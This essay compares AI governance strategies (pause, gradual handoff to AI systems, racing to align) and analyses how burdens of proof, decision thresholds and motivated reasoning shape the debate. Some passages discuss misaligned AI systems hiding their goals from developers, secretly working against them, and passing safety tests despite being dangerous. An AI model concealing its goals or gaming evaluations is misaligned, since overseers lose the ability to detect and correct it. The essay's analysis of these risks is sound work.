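# Unequal burdens of proof in comparing AI strategies: pause, gradual handoff and racing to align

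## The three strategies and what a burden of proof is

People who take the risks of advanced AI seriously disagree about what to do. Some want to stop developing more capable systems, some want to slow development and hand work over to AI in stages, and some want to keep pace with rivals while making the technology safe. Each group tends to examine how the other strategies could fail more closely than how its own could. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a proposal for slowing AI down. Critics called it naive about people's ability to coordinate. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, noticed that the same critics did not seem to think it naive to assume that superintelligence would go well by default. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, includes Buterin's remark among dozens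 of reactions.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend, and alignment is the work of getting it to do so. It can be hard to tell whether a system is aligned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2040*, gave a core reason in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026): a capable system with the wrong goals might recognise that it has them and hide this until hiding no longer matters. Developers would then see the error too late to fix it. All three strategies allow for eventually building an aligned superintelligence, but they differ on how much time alignment needs and who has to do what to get that time.

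### Who acts, in what order, and what counts as success

A pause plan halts the development of more capable AI, normally by international agreement, until someone can show that continuing is safe. Governments have to act first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes two steps. Countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. They may then use it for a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most capable systems. The moratorium would last until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades of research. Someone can support the first step while undecided about the second, and the paper holds that the first should be uncontroversial.

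A pause plan succeeds if the halt holds and the research done in the meantime gives good grounds for ending it. People also call a full halt a shutdown, though most versions are less permanent than that word suggests. The 2025 forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes the aim as stopping the race first and building aligned superintelligence later, from a better position.

A gradual-handoff plan slows development and passes research and decisions to AI systems in stages, as people come to trust them. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the most precise account of the last stage. It defines deferring as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. People might also defer only partly, for instance by handing over alignment research but keeping strategic choices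 until later systems can handle those too. The post recommends full deference only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability the job requires, probably no more capable than top human experts, because more capable systems are harder to align and more likely to secretly work against their developers.

AI developers are the main actors here, while governments slow the pace. The strategy succeeds if the AIs deal with the dangers of powerful AI without seizing power themselves, and humans keep control of long-run questions such as how Earth should be governed. The first AIs trusted with this work need only be good enough to make the next generation more trustworthy, and that generation must do the same for the one after. Redwood Research calls the range of AIs that can sustain this self-correction the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like it exists, though it may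 be hard to reach.

Developers have a reason to slow down even if the AIs can improve themselves, because keeping the AIs trustworthy takes effort that could otherwise go into making them more capable. Redwood Research thinks the extra effort could be negligible, or could be ten times the effort that capability itself takes. Whatever the amount, this work takes time, and a developer with a rival close behind has little to spare. Redwood's post is mostly about handing over in a rush, but Redwood says there that gaining more time would be far better.

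A race-to-align plan keeps development at competitive speed and tries to solve alignment along the way. The label is descriptive, not one its supporters chose. The physicist Max Tegmark used a similar one, "Race to superintelligence safely", when he sorted the AI safety community into two camps. As *Plan 1 and Plan 2* reports it, people in this camp typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country should therefore build it first. The post replaces this unflattering description with a milder one: trying to make the transition go well even while stuck in a race.

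In racing to align, companies act without needing their rivals' agreement, perhaps with help from their government. They stay at the frontier and study alignment on the newest systems. If they get far enough ahead, they can use some of the lead to work on safety before taking the last steps to superintelligence. The plan succeeds if one of them builds an aligned superintelligence before anyone builds an unaligned one.

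Someone who builds AI and worries about it can give a better reason for building it than inevitability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recalls how he decided to enter the field. People asked him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as though the odds of disaster were fixed. He came to think that the odds depend on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on how societies govern them. If that is right, it matters a good deal who is at the frontier. It does not follow that they should go fast, and Amodei's essay calls for limits on speed.

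### Plans A, B, C, D and S

Much of the current debate labels plans with letters. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote about Plans A to D in 2025. He also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario that offers five options, with five other named authors. In it, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election, the candidates propose rival plans, and the winner starts carrying one out in 2029. The right-hand column below matches each option to the strategies just described.

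| Plan | What happens | Nearest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down together | Gradual handoff, with a pause inside it |
| B | The US fights China's AI effort, by sabotage for example, to gain time | Race to align, with a lead won by force |
| C | The leader "burns the lead", spending its head start on safety | Race to align |
| D | Developers race to superintelligence | Race to align, with the least time for safety |
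| S | Governments shut it all down | Pause |

Plan A is the hardest to classify. The AI Futures Project presents it as what should happen, though people may read it as a forecast because of its title. Its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarises it as an arms control deal in which two countries regulate frontier AI jointly so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox four principles behind it: buy time, make AI research almost entirely public, spread access widely, and keep progress reversible. To keep progress reversible, the plan has the countries destroy the data centres they built under the deal if it collapses. Otherwise, the computing power added during the deal would make a new race faster than the old one.

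Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The American president proposes a joint regime, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Companies in both countries keep training better systems under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop raising capability when AIs are around the level of the best human minds, and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Around 2040, if people are very certain by then that the AIs are aligned, governments hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. For example, an AI would have the final say over launching nuclear weapons, while elected or appointed humans kept running day-to-day policy. Superintelligence comes soon afterwards, about ten years later than the authors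 think it would have come without the deal.

The plan calls for a slowdown, then a pause, then a handoff. If alignment turns out harder than expected, the pause can continue indefinitely. Brief summaries leave out most of this. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the prescription as "slow everything down", and the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objected to it as one more proposal to pause and work out later what to do. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, answered that the plan recommends scaling quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and pausing only then. Tabarrok replied, also fairly, that the first item on the plan's list is to buy time.

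Plans A and S both begin with an enforceable agreement to end the race, but they differ on what to do with the time that follows. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for a shutdown but doubts that it would last. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count lasted barely two years. Hidden computing power and ever cheaper hardware would also gradually weaken any long halt. He concludes that the world should plan to get whatever it wants from an agreement within a decade or two.

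### Backing several plans, or none of them

Many people fit under more than one strategy in the table. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours a shutdown and doubts that Plan A would work as written. He would still accept an attempt at it, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Redwood Research has published advice for a rushed handoff, while its chief scientist co-wrote a plan for avoiding the rush. The handoff stage is also not specific to one plan. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author noted that their fullest written treatment of this stage takes the perspective of Plan C, with much less lead time than Plan A would give.

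The developers are mixed cases too. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. It also reports that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Amodei wants in law, including a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A company can, without contradiction, race under current rules and lobby for rules that would slow it down, though it is fair to question whether the lobbying is sincere.

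*Plan 1 and Plan 2* points out that a person who thinks an international halt very unlikely can still think it would be good, and that a person who works for a halt can be glad someone is preparing in case it fails. Its author suspects that asking people which side they are on makes this harder to see. One commenter disagreed in part, arguing that people who have given up on stopping the race and trust their own side's alignment work most have a reason to speed up.

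Some people reject the choice altogether. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable system and its effects in the world. Many AI chief executives score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who treat slowing capability as the main way to stay safe. The chart therefore places racers and pausers close together. The opposite corner contains people who take existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

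Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the quadrant that takes both things seriously. In medicine, for example, one camp predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds drugs. They think the reply is correct and that the useful work begins with asking how to make testing faster without making it worse. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but their priorities are reforming institutions and making society more resilient, with alignment as one defence among many. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

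How far this lets them avoid the three-way choice depends partly on whether human and organisational change sets the pace, as they expect. Their first tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously and plan to repeat the tests as models improve. If the results changed, they would find it harder to set aside the question of speed.

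### Burden of proof, standard of proof, baseline and failure mode

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever carries it loses the argument if the evidence does not turn up. Suppose two sisters inherit a house with an old oak leaning over the roof. Ana wants to fell it and Ruth wants to leave it alone. A tree surgeon inspects the oak and can't tell whether it is dangerous. If the sisters have agreed to keep the tree unless someone shows it is dangerous, Ana has the burden and the oak stays. If they have agreed to fell it unless someone shows it is safe, Ruth has the burden and the oak comes down.

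The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. Ana might have to find a soft patch in the trunk, or produce a written opinion that the tree will probably fall within five years. The baseline is what the sisters assume will happen if they do nothing. People often mistakenly use the present as the baseline. Ruth may be thinking of the oak as it stands today, when she should compare felling it with the oak as it will be in ten years. A failure mode is a specific way for a choice to end badly. The trunk could come through the roof in a storm, or the felling crew could drop a limb on the neighbour's greenhouse. If Ruth lists six failure modes for felling the oak and none for keeping it, saying only that it has stood for a century, the sisters have examined only one of the choices.

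People also assign burdens of proof when they argue about AI. Tabarrok wrote that nobody should make big sacrifices of property rights without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". That puts the burden on whoever wants to slow down, and sets a high standard for meeting it. Alexander instead puts the burden on people who propose alternatives to Plan A. He offers the plan as a minimum, and suggests that voters ask any politician with a different idea whether it would lead to an outcome at least as good.

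Disputes about the baseline are less visible but probably matter more. Buterin thought the critics' attitude made complete sense if AI is a normal technology and no sense if superintelligence could arrive by 2030, and he said he did not know which was the case. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* asks opponents of an international halt to compare it with what would happen by default, without coordination, rather than with the hopeful case in which the US uses its whole lead for safety. In the terms of *AI 2040*, that means comparing Plan S with Plan D, not with a well-run Plan C. Mowshowitz describes Plan D as the path the world is mostly still on. It is both one of the five options and the baseline for the other four, and it can go ahead without anyone arguing for it.

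## Which plan must be proved, and when an unequal burden is justified

Plan D has this advantage because most countries let companies build more capable AI unless a government steps in. That does not settle whether people who want a pause should have to prove their case first.

### Two opposite assignments

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose defended the current default, under which AI development continues unless advocates of a moratorium prove their case. She observed that governments do not pause most new technologies. She also argued that a moratorium is a heavy-handed use of state power, so nobody should lobby for one unless its benefits clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks. She concluded that advocates of a moratorium have the burden of proof and must meet a fairly high standard.

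Most of her essay argues for a separate claim, that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. She would need evidence for this claim whichever side had the burden of proof. A reader could reject it and still agree that pause advocates must make their case first.

The best-known version of the opposite view is the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. Under this rule, development stays prohibited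 if neither side wins the argument.

The sentence contains no argument, but its supporters reason roughly as follows. Superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, and nobody yet knows how to rule that out. Companies in other high-risk industries have to show that their activities keep risk below an acceptable level, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes the same rule for advanced AI. So AI developers should have to show this too before they build superintelligence.

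Experts disagree about the danger. As long as they do, Belrose's rule permits development and the signatories' rule prohibits it, so the choice of rule largely determines the policy.

It is unclear how heavy a burden the signatories intended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the same sentence as an unequivocal call for a global ban. They could both be right, since a burden that nobody can meet has the effect of a ban. A commenter on the forum post *Reframing the burden of proof* preferred the term "burden of evidence". In practice, a company would report how hard it had looked for problems and what it had found, which isn't proof. Another commenter worried that a very strict rule would hold back a responsible developer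 and let a less responsible one develop the technology first.

Some legislators have since gone further. Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026) relays a report that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on developing and deploying superintelligence. If the ban is permanent, developers have no burden to meet, because no evidence would lift it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the US and the UK. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back the UK bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

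### What a presumption does

A presumption is a claim that stands until someone gives a good enough reason against it. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) begins its history of the idea with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote on rhetoric. Whately insisted that a presumption in favour of a claim puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it, and does not mean that the claim is probably true. His examples include the presumption of innocence and the presumption in favour of existing institutions.

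Whately also described a "Presumption against every Change", and the reply that every restriction is in itself an evil, so anyone who defends one has to show that it prevents something worse. Belrose's argument closely resembles that reply. The signatories could appeal to the presumption against change, since few changes would be larger than building superintelligence. Whately thought presumptions varied in strength, but he left people to judge by common sense which of two was stronger, and that has not settled this case.

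The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that ordinary argument, unlike a court, has no one with the authority to make such rules. Outside court, he thought, telling opponents they have the burden of proof amounts to asking them for a favour. The only penalty for refusing is that the audience may remain unconvinced.

Douglas Walton, who co-wrote the history, treats presumption as a move in a conversation. One person puts forward a claim so that the discussion can proceed, and the other can reject it immediately. If they don't, both are committed to it, and anyone who later wants to withdraw has to give a good reason. Belrose makes this move when she asks her readers to grant at the outset that the burden lies with pause advocates. Godden and Walton point out the difficulty that a presumption takes as little support to propose as an assumption but counts for as much as a claim backed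 by evidence, so a shrewd opponent should refuse every one.

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford raised a more basic doubt in 2007. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold for the evidence, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. People in a discussion often want only to become more or less confident of something, so they may have no threshold. It is then not obvious what a burden of proof is for. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) responds by defending a modified version of the legal model for use outside court.

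*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* suggests how much of this both sides could accept. In its main example, a man comes to clean his brother's gutters and finds that only his brother's ladder is long enough. Because he values his life more than clean gutters, he should not climb the ladder without good evidence that it is safe, but he needs no evidence to stay on the ground. By contrast, a driver who is late for an appointment and comes to a fork in the road needs equally strong evidence to go left or right, because a wrong turn is equally bad in either direction.

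If the man only wants to know whether the ladder is safe, the burden of proof is equal again. Any evidence that makes "safe" more likely makes "unsafe" less likely by the same amount. He can sensibly stay on the ground even if he thinks the ladder is probably safe.

The same separation applies to AI. The likelihood of catastrophe is a factual question, and claims that it is high or low need the same quality of evidence. Decisions about what governments should do may call for unequal standards. A racer who concludes that AI is safe because nobody has proved it dangerous, or a pause advocate who concludes that it is dangerous because nobody has proved it safe, has turned a rule for acting into a belief about the world.

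### How much risk is enough

If the costs of the two possible mistakes are known, the standard of proof follows by arithmetic. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if development continues. Suppose that a pause would avert a loss L if the catastrophe was coming, and would waste an amount C if it was not. Without a pause, the expected loss is p × L. With a pause, it is (1 − p) × C. Pausing is better when

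p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

If the loss from a catastrophe is 19 times the loss from a needless pause, the threshold for pausing is 1/20, or 5%. If the two losses are equal, it is 50%. Two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% can therefore disagree about pausing, because 20% is above the first threshold and below the second. The threshold is 20% when the loss from a catastrophe is four times the loss from a needless pause, so they should probably be arguing about whether the ratio is higher or lower than that.

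The same numbers also produce the precautionary rule. When L is 19 times C, continuing makes sense only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is at least 95%. This rule treats both mistakes in the same way, and the burden looks much heavier for developers than for their critics because one mistake is much worse than the other.

Both quantities are hard to estimate. C should include the people who would have lived if AI had found a cure sooner. L might include every generation that extinction would prevent. If L is 9,999 times C, the threshold drops to 0.01%, and the decision depends almost entirely on the formula's simplifications.

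The most important of these is that the pause works and creates no danger of its own. The formula is easy to repair. Let q be the probability of catastrophe with the pause in place, whatever the cause. Count C as a cost that society pays whenever it pauses, so that the full loss from a catastrophe is C + L. Continuing has an expected loss of p × (C + L), and pausing has one of C + q × (C + L). Pausing is now better when

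p − q > C / (C + L).

The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to how much the pause reduces the risk. If the risk is 20% and the threshold is 5 percentage points, a pause that cut the risk to 10% would easily be worth it, but one that cut it only to 16% would not. If a pause raised the risk to 22%, no stakes could justify it, and higher stakes would make it a worse choice.

Belrose argues for that last case. She expects that hardware would keep improving during a pause, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended, and that research would move to less careful countries. She also fears that a world government strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. If she is right, she can win the argument without relying on the burden of proof. Otherwise, pointing out that governments leave most technologies alone helps her very little, because it is almost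 no evidence about p − q.

The formula also covers only a choice between pausing and carrying on. Gradual handoff and a race to align that uses a lead for safety work each impose their own losses and leave some risk of catastrophe. With more than two options, it is sensible to add the losses each plan imposes to its expected loss from catastrophe and look for the smallest total. This method gives no plan a presumption in its favour.

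### Stakes, irreversibility and waiting

People who want a heavier burden on developers usually point to the size of the stakes, which is a good reason but one that L already includes. Someone who lowers the threshold to 5% because extinction would be so terrible should not then reject an honest estimate of 3% for the same reason. The stakes also apply to more than one plan, since extinction would be just as bad if it came from a botched handoff in 2040 as from a race in 2029.

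The formula leaves out irreversibility, which affects whether people can use what they learn later. Suppose a long pause would mean a loss of 10 units and a catastrophe a loss of 40, which puts the threshold for a long pause at 25%. If the risk is 20%, continuing has an expected loss of 8 and beats the long pause. Now suppose that a short pause, with a loss of 1 unit, would reveal whether the danger was real. Governments would then impose the long pause only in the one case in five where they needed it, and the expected loss would be 1 + (0.2 × 10) = 3. The short pause is by far the best choice, even though the risk is below the threshold for a long one.

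Economists call this gain option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. If the short pause revealed nothing, governments would face the same choice as before, and the 1 unit lost to the pause would raise the expected loss from 8 to 9. Belrose's complaint that a pause would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on old models therefore matters a great deal. A halt would yield less information than a slowdown if most of what researchers need to learn comes from stronger systems, but it looks better if they can learn it from existing ones.

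Carrying on can also be a way of waiting, if people expect a small disaster to warn them before a large one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. His advice is sound if the next warning might come too late to use, but weaker if warnings will keep arriving while there is still time to respond.

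A pause could also be hard to reverse. A treaty that lapses on a fixed date keeps more options open than a world authority that can extend its own mandate. Critics who fear permanent tyranny are arguing from irreversibility, so anyone who uses that argument against developers has to take theirs seriously.

### Prior evidence, and who has it

Belrose's observation that governments do not pause most technologies is partly evidence for starting with a low estimate of the next one's risk, since most new technologies turned out to be tolerable and people who predicted disaster were often wrong. How low the estimate should be depends on which technologies AI is compared with. Nobody paused dishwashers or bicycles, but developers of reactors and new medicines usually have to show that their products are safe before selling them.

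The starting estimate, whatever its value, should enter the calculation only once, as part of p. Someone who begins with a low p because past alarms were false would count those alarms twice by also demanding extraordinary evidence because of them.

The absence of evidence of danger can also mean different things for different technologies. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a forum post that wants AI companies to carry the burden, notes that in many accounts of AI takeover the models have reasons to hide their dangerous properties. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and safe systems always pass a certain test. If dangerous systems pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 11%. If they can hide well enough to pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 18%. In the second case, developers who report clean results have shown very little, even if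 they were honest and careful.

The post says it is reasonable to think that progress may be gradual and failures easy to notice, but risky to bet on it. It also predicts that many of the best tests will come from the companies, which have more resources than outside auditors. This gives developers a duty to produce evidence, regardless of which side should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* distinguishes the requirement to have sufficient evidence for a view from the requirement to supply that evidence to a discussion. A person could agree with Belrose that development should proceed when the evidence is inconclusive and still insist that companies publish their test results.

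Pause advocates should supply the details of enforcement, because they know which data centres they want inspected and who would inspect them, while their critics have to guess.

### The status quo

Belrose's presumption favours what governments already do. People tend to prefer existing arrangements, sometimes for no good reason. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable service.

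Bostrom and Ord devised a test for this bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that reducing it would be bad too, they believe that its present value is better than any nearby value. Few values can be, so they owe an explanation. They might have a good one. For example, the average ratio of heart size to body size is probably about right, because evolution would have weeded out worse ratios.

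The pace of AI development is a quantity of this kind. Some people who oppose slowing it down think it would be good to speed it up, and the test is no objection to their view. Anyone who opposes both changes thinks that competition between a handful of companies has produced roughly the right speed by accident, and should explain how that happened.

A second version of the test uses a story, adapted here from Bostrom and Ord's example about intelligence and a poisoned water supply. Suppose an earthquake at a chip factory halves the pace of AI progress, and governments restore the old pace with subsidies. Years later the factory reopens, and if nobody does anything, AI will advance much faster than it did before the earthquake. Someone who opposed slowing AI down before the earthquake, and also thought that speeding it up would be bad, should now want governments to hold it to the old pace,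 which means asking them to slow AI down. If they don't want that, they may have preferred the old pace only because it was the status quo.

Pause advocates pass the test easily, since they think slower is better, but passing it isn't enough to justify a halt. Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. Someone can consistently believe that AI development should go at half its present speed and that stopping it would be a mistake. Many supporters of a gradual handoff hold roughly this view.

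People can also defend the status quo by arguing that changing it isn't worth the trouble. Bostrom and Ord give the example of American reluctance to adopt the metric system, which is better but might not justify the effort of switching. Risk is another possible defence, but in their view uncertainty favours leaving things alone only if the expected harm from a change is greater than the expected benefit. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that the test needs modifying, is useful in fewer situations than its inventors supposed, and has a burden that can be met in a way they overlooked. It is safest to respond to a failed test by asking for reasons to keep the current pace, rather than concluding that the pace is wrong.

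There is also some doubt about which status quo deserves protection. If governments keep leaving AI developers mostly alone, the world will change very quickly, while keeping the world free of superintelligence would require a large change in what governments do. A presumption in favour of the status quo therefore supports both sides until someone specifies whether it protects current policy or the absence of superintelligence.

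### Who imposes the risk

People need more justification for risking everyone's lives, as an AI company does, than for risking only their own, as a climber does. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, gives this as a reason for putting the burden of proof on developers. He told Hardin that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether it was acceptable. In an American poll that the institute published alongside the Statement, 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing unregulated development.

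The principle is reasonable, and the poll gives some support for applying it here, although the group that released the poll was campaigning for the result it got. Americans also cannot consent for everyone else, whether to a race or to a global prohibition. A pause that delayed a cure by ten years would harm a patient in Kenya who had not agreed to it.

Bans impose restrictions on people as well. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw traits its own sponsors attribute to existing systems, and would punish people now for what later systems might do. Similarly, criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because the law values protecting people's rights more than punishing every offender.

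These considerations conflict, and they do not have equal weight. Dying because someone else built a product is much worse than losing the freedom to build it. Still, the consent argument applies to more than racing. People who think that developers need the public's permission to build superintelligence should also want permission for the handover of nuclear decisions in *AI 2040*, even if the governments involved had worked carefully toward it for ten years.

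### When precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. Suppose nobody may take a step that might lead to catastrophe until someone has shown that it will not. Continuing to build AI breaks this rule. A global pause also breaks it if enforcement might lead to tyranny or war. So does a gradual handoff, since the AIs that receive the work might be hiding their goals. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people apply it to the danger they are thinking about and overlook the others.

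Defenders of precaution have narrowed the principle in response. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would choose the option with the least bad worst case only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, the cautious option guarantees an outcome people can live with, they care little about gaining more than that, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. The narrower principle avoids paralysis because these conditions seldom hold. People dispute whether they hold for AI. Critics who expect a pause to end in tyranny, for example, deny that it guarantees a tolerable outcome.

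Daniel Steel, another philosopher, says that anyone using a version of the principle to recommend a precaution should first check whether the same version would rule that precaution out. If a plausible story of development leading to catastrophe is enough to stop development, a similar story about a pause is enough to stop the pause. If stronger evidence is required, both stories have to meet that standard, and perhaps only one will. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophic or irreversible harm, so the remaining disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

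Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about improving human intelligence. It would create new risks, but it might also help people notice and prevent others, and a fair assessment has to include both. An aligned superintelligence might likewise prevent pandemics. That possible benefit counts in favor of a race, but also in favor of a handoff or a pause that eventually ends, though the pause would delay it.

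### Telling a fair burden from an unfair one

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines Heraclitus, the philosopher who held that nobody steps into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler. Heraclitus tells ranchers that the cow he took is no longer the cow they owned, but when he takes the money to the bank, he expects the banker to remember who he is. There is nothing wrong with his high standard for identity except that he applies it only to other people's property.

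In Alexander's second example, which is closer to policy, a team of economists shows that the minimum wage helps the economy, and an official called the Science Czar asks for stronger statistics. The team supplies them. He then asks for a randomised trial, and after that he worries about unpublished studies. When someone finds a weak and statistically insignificant trend the other way in six restaurants in Ohio, he declares the question settled. Nobody could have detected his double standard by examining his requests one at a time, because each was sensible. People also apply double standards without noticing, because they look harder for flaws in conclusions they dislike.

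An unequal burden of proof is fair if the person who imposes it states the reason for it and applies that reason to every plan it fits. The burdens can still be very unequal. A man deciding whether to climb a ladder to clean his gutters needs good evidence to climb but none to stay on the ground, because falling is much worse than having dirty gutters, and that reason would apply to any ladder. But a reason can be applied consistently and still be bad. Someone who refused to use anything until experts unanimously declared it safe would satisfy the rule, but could use almost nothing.

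Belrose's reason is that heavy-handed state action needs clear net benefits. This applies to a moratorium, but also to an American campaign to sabotage Chinese AI and to a treaty that lets two governments limit what companies may build. A critic who demands clear net benefits from Plan S but not from Plan B is using the standard to favor the plan they already prefer.

The signatories want consensus on safety before anyone builds superintelligence. That requirement applies to every plan that ends with superintelligence, including a slow handoff under a treaty. If their reason is that nobody should risk an irreversible catastrophe without such a consensus, that reason may also apply to enforcing a global ban, and they would need to give evidence that the enforcers could not entrench themselves. Or they could explain why enforcement is different, which would give critics a specific claim to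 check. They might argue, for example, that governments can undo a treaty but not the creation of a superintelligence.

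## Why people examine opposing plans harder

Few people set out to apply a double standard. Suppose a research group reports that inspectors could find most hidden AI data centres from satellite images and electricity records. A supporter of a pause reads only the summary and finds it convincing. A supporter of racing to align wonders about smaller sites, checks the appendix and learns that the group tried its method only on very large ones. Then another group reports a training method that stops AI systems from deceiving their developers. The supporter of racing accepts the summary, while the pause supporter checks the appendix and learns that the group tested only small models.

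Both readers have found a real flaw, but each now knows a weakness only in the other's plan. After a few years of reading like this, each could have a long, accurate list of reasons the other's plan will fail.

### How a wish turns into a conclusion

Psychologists call the general habit motivated reasoning. People like or dislike a conclusion before they have thought about the evidence, and that reaction changes how much proof they require. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described people as asking "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. Almost any claim has some evidence for it and some against it, so people can usually justify accepting the claims they like and rejecting the ones they don't.

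The best-known demonstration is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong views, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The experimenters swapped the studies' research methods between students, so the method used in the study supporting deterrence for some students was used in the study opposing it for others.

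The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that supported their view and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave an average of −0.3 to the study that supported their view and −2.1 to the other. This tendency to rate evidence more highly when it fits one's views is called biased assimilation.

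The shift in standards also affects when people stop looking for evidence. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the experimenters had made up. The test paper never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those with the bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it.

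People do the same with arguments. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) report two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. This extra effort is often called motivated scepticism, though in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) used the term for a broader set of habits. They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 politics students. They told the students to be even-handed and to expect to explain the issue to others, which should have made them more careful.

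The students still did not treat both sides fairly. On average they spent only a second or two longer on opposing arguments, but those who knew most about politics or felt most strongly spent about four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25–50%. When the second group of students wrote down their thoughts, they wrote more about opposing arguments, and nearly all of those thoughts were criticisms. In another task, students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with the organisation behind it. Well-informed opponents of gun control typically opened six from their own side and two from the other.

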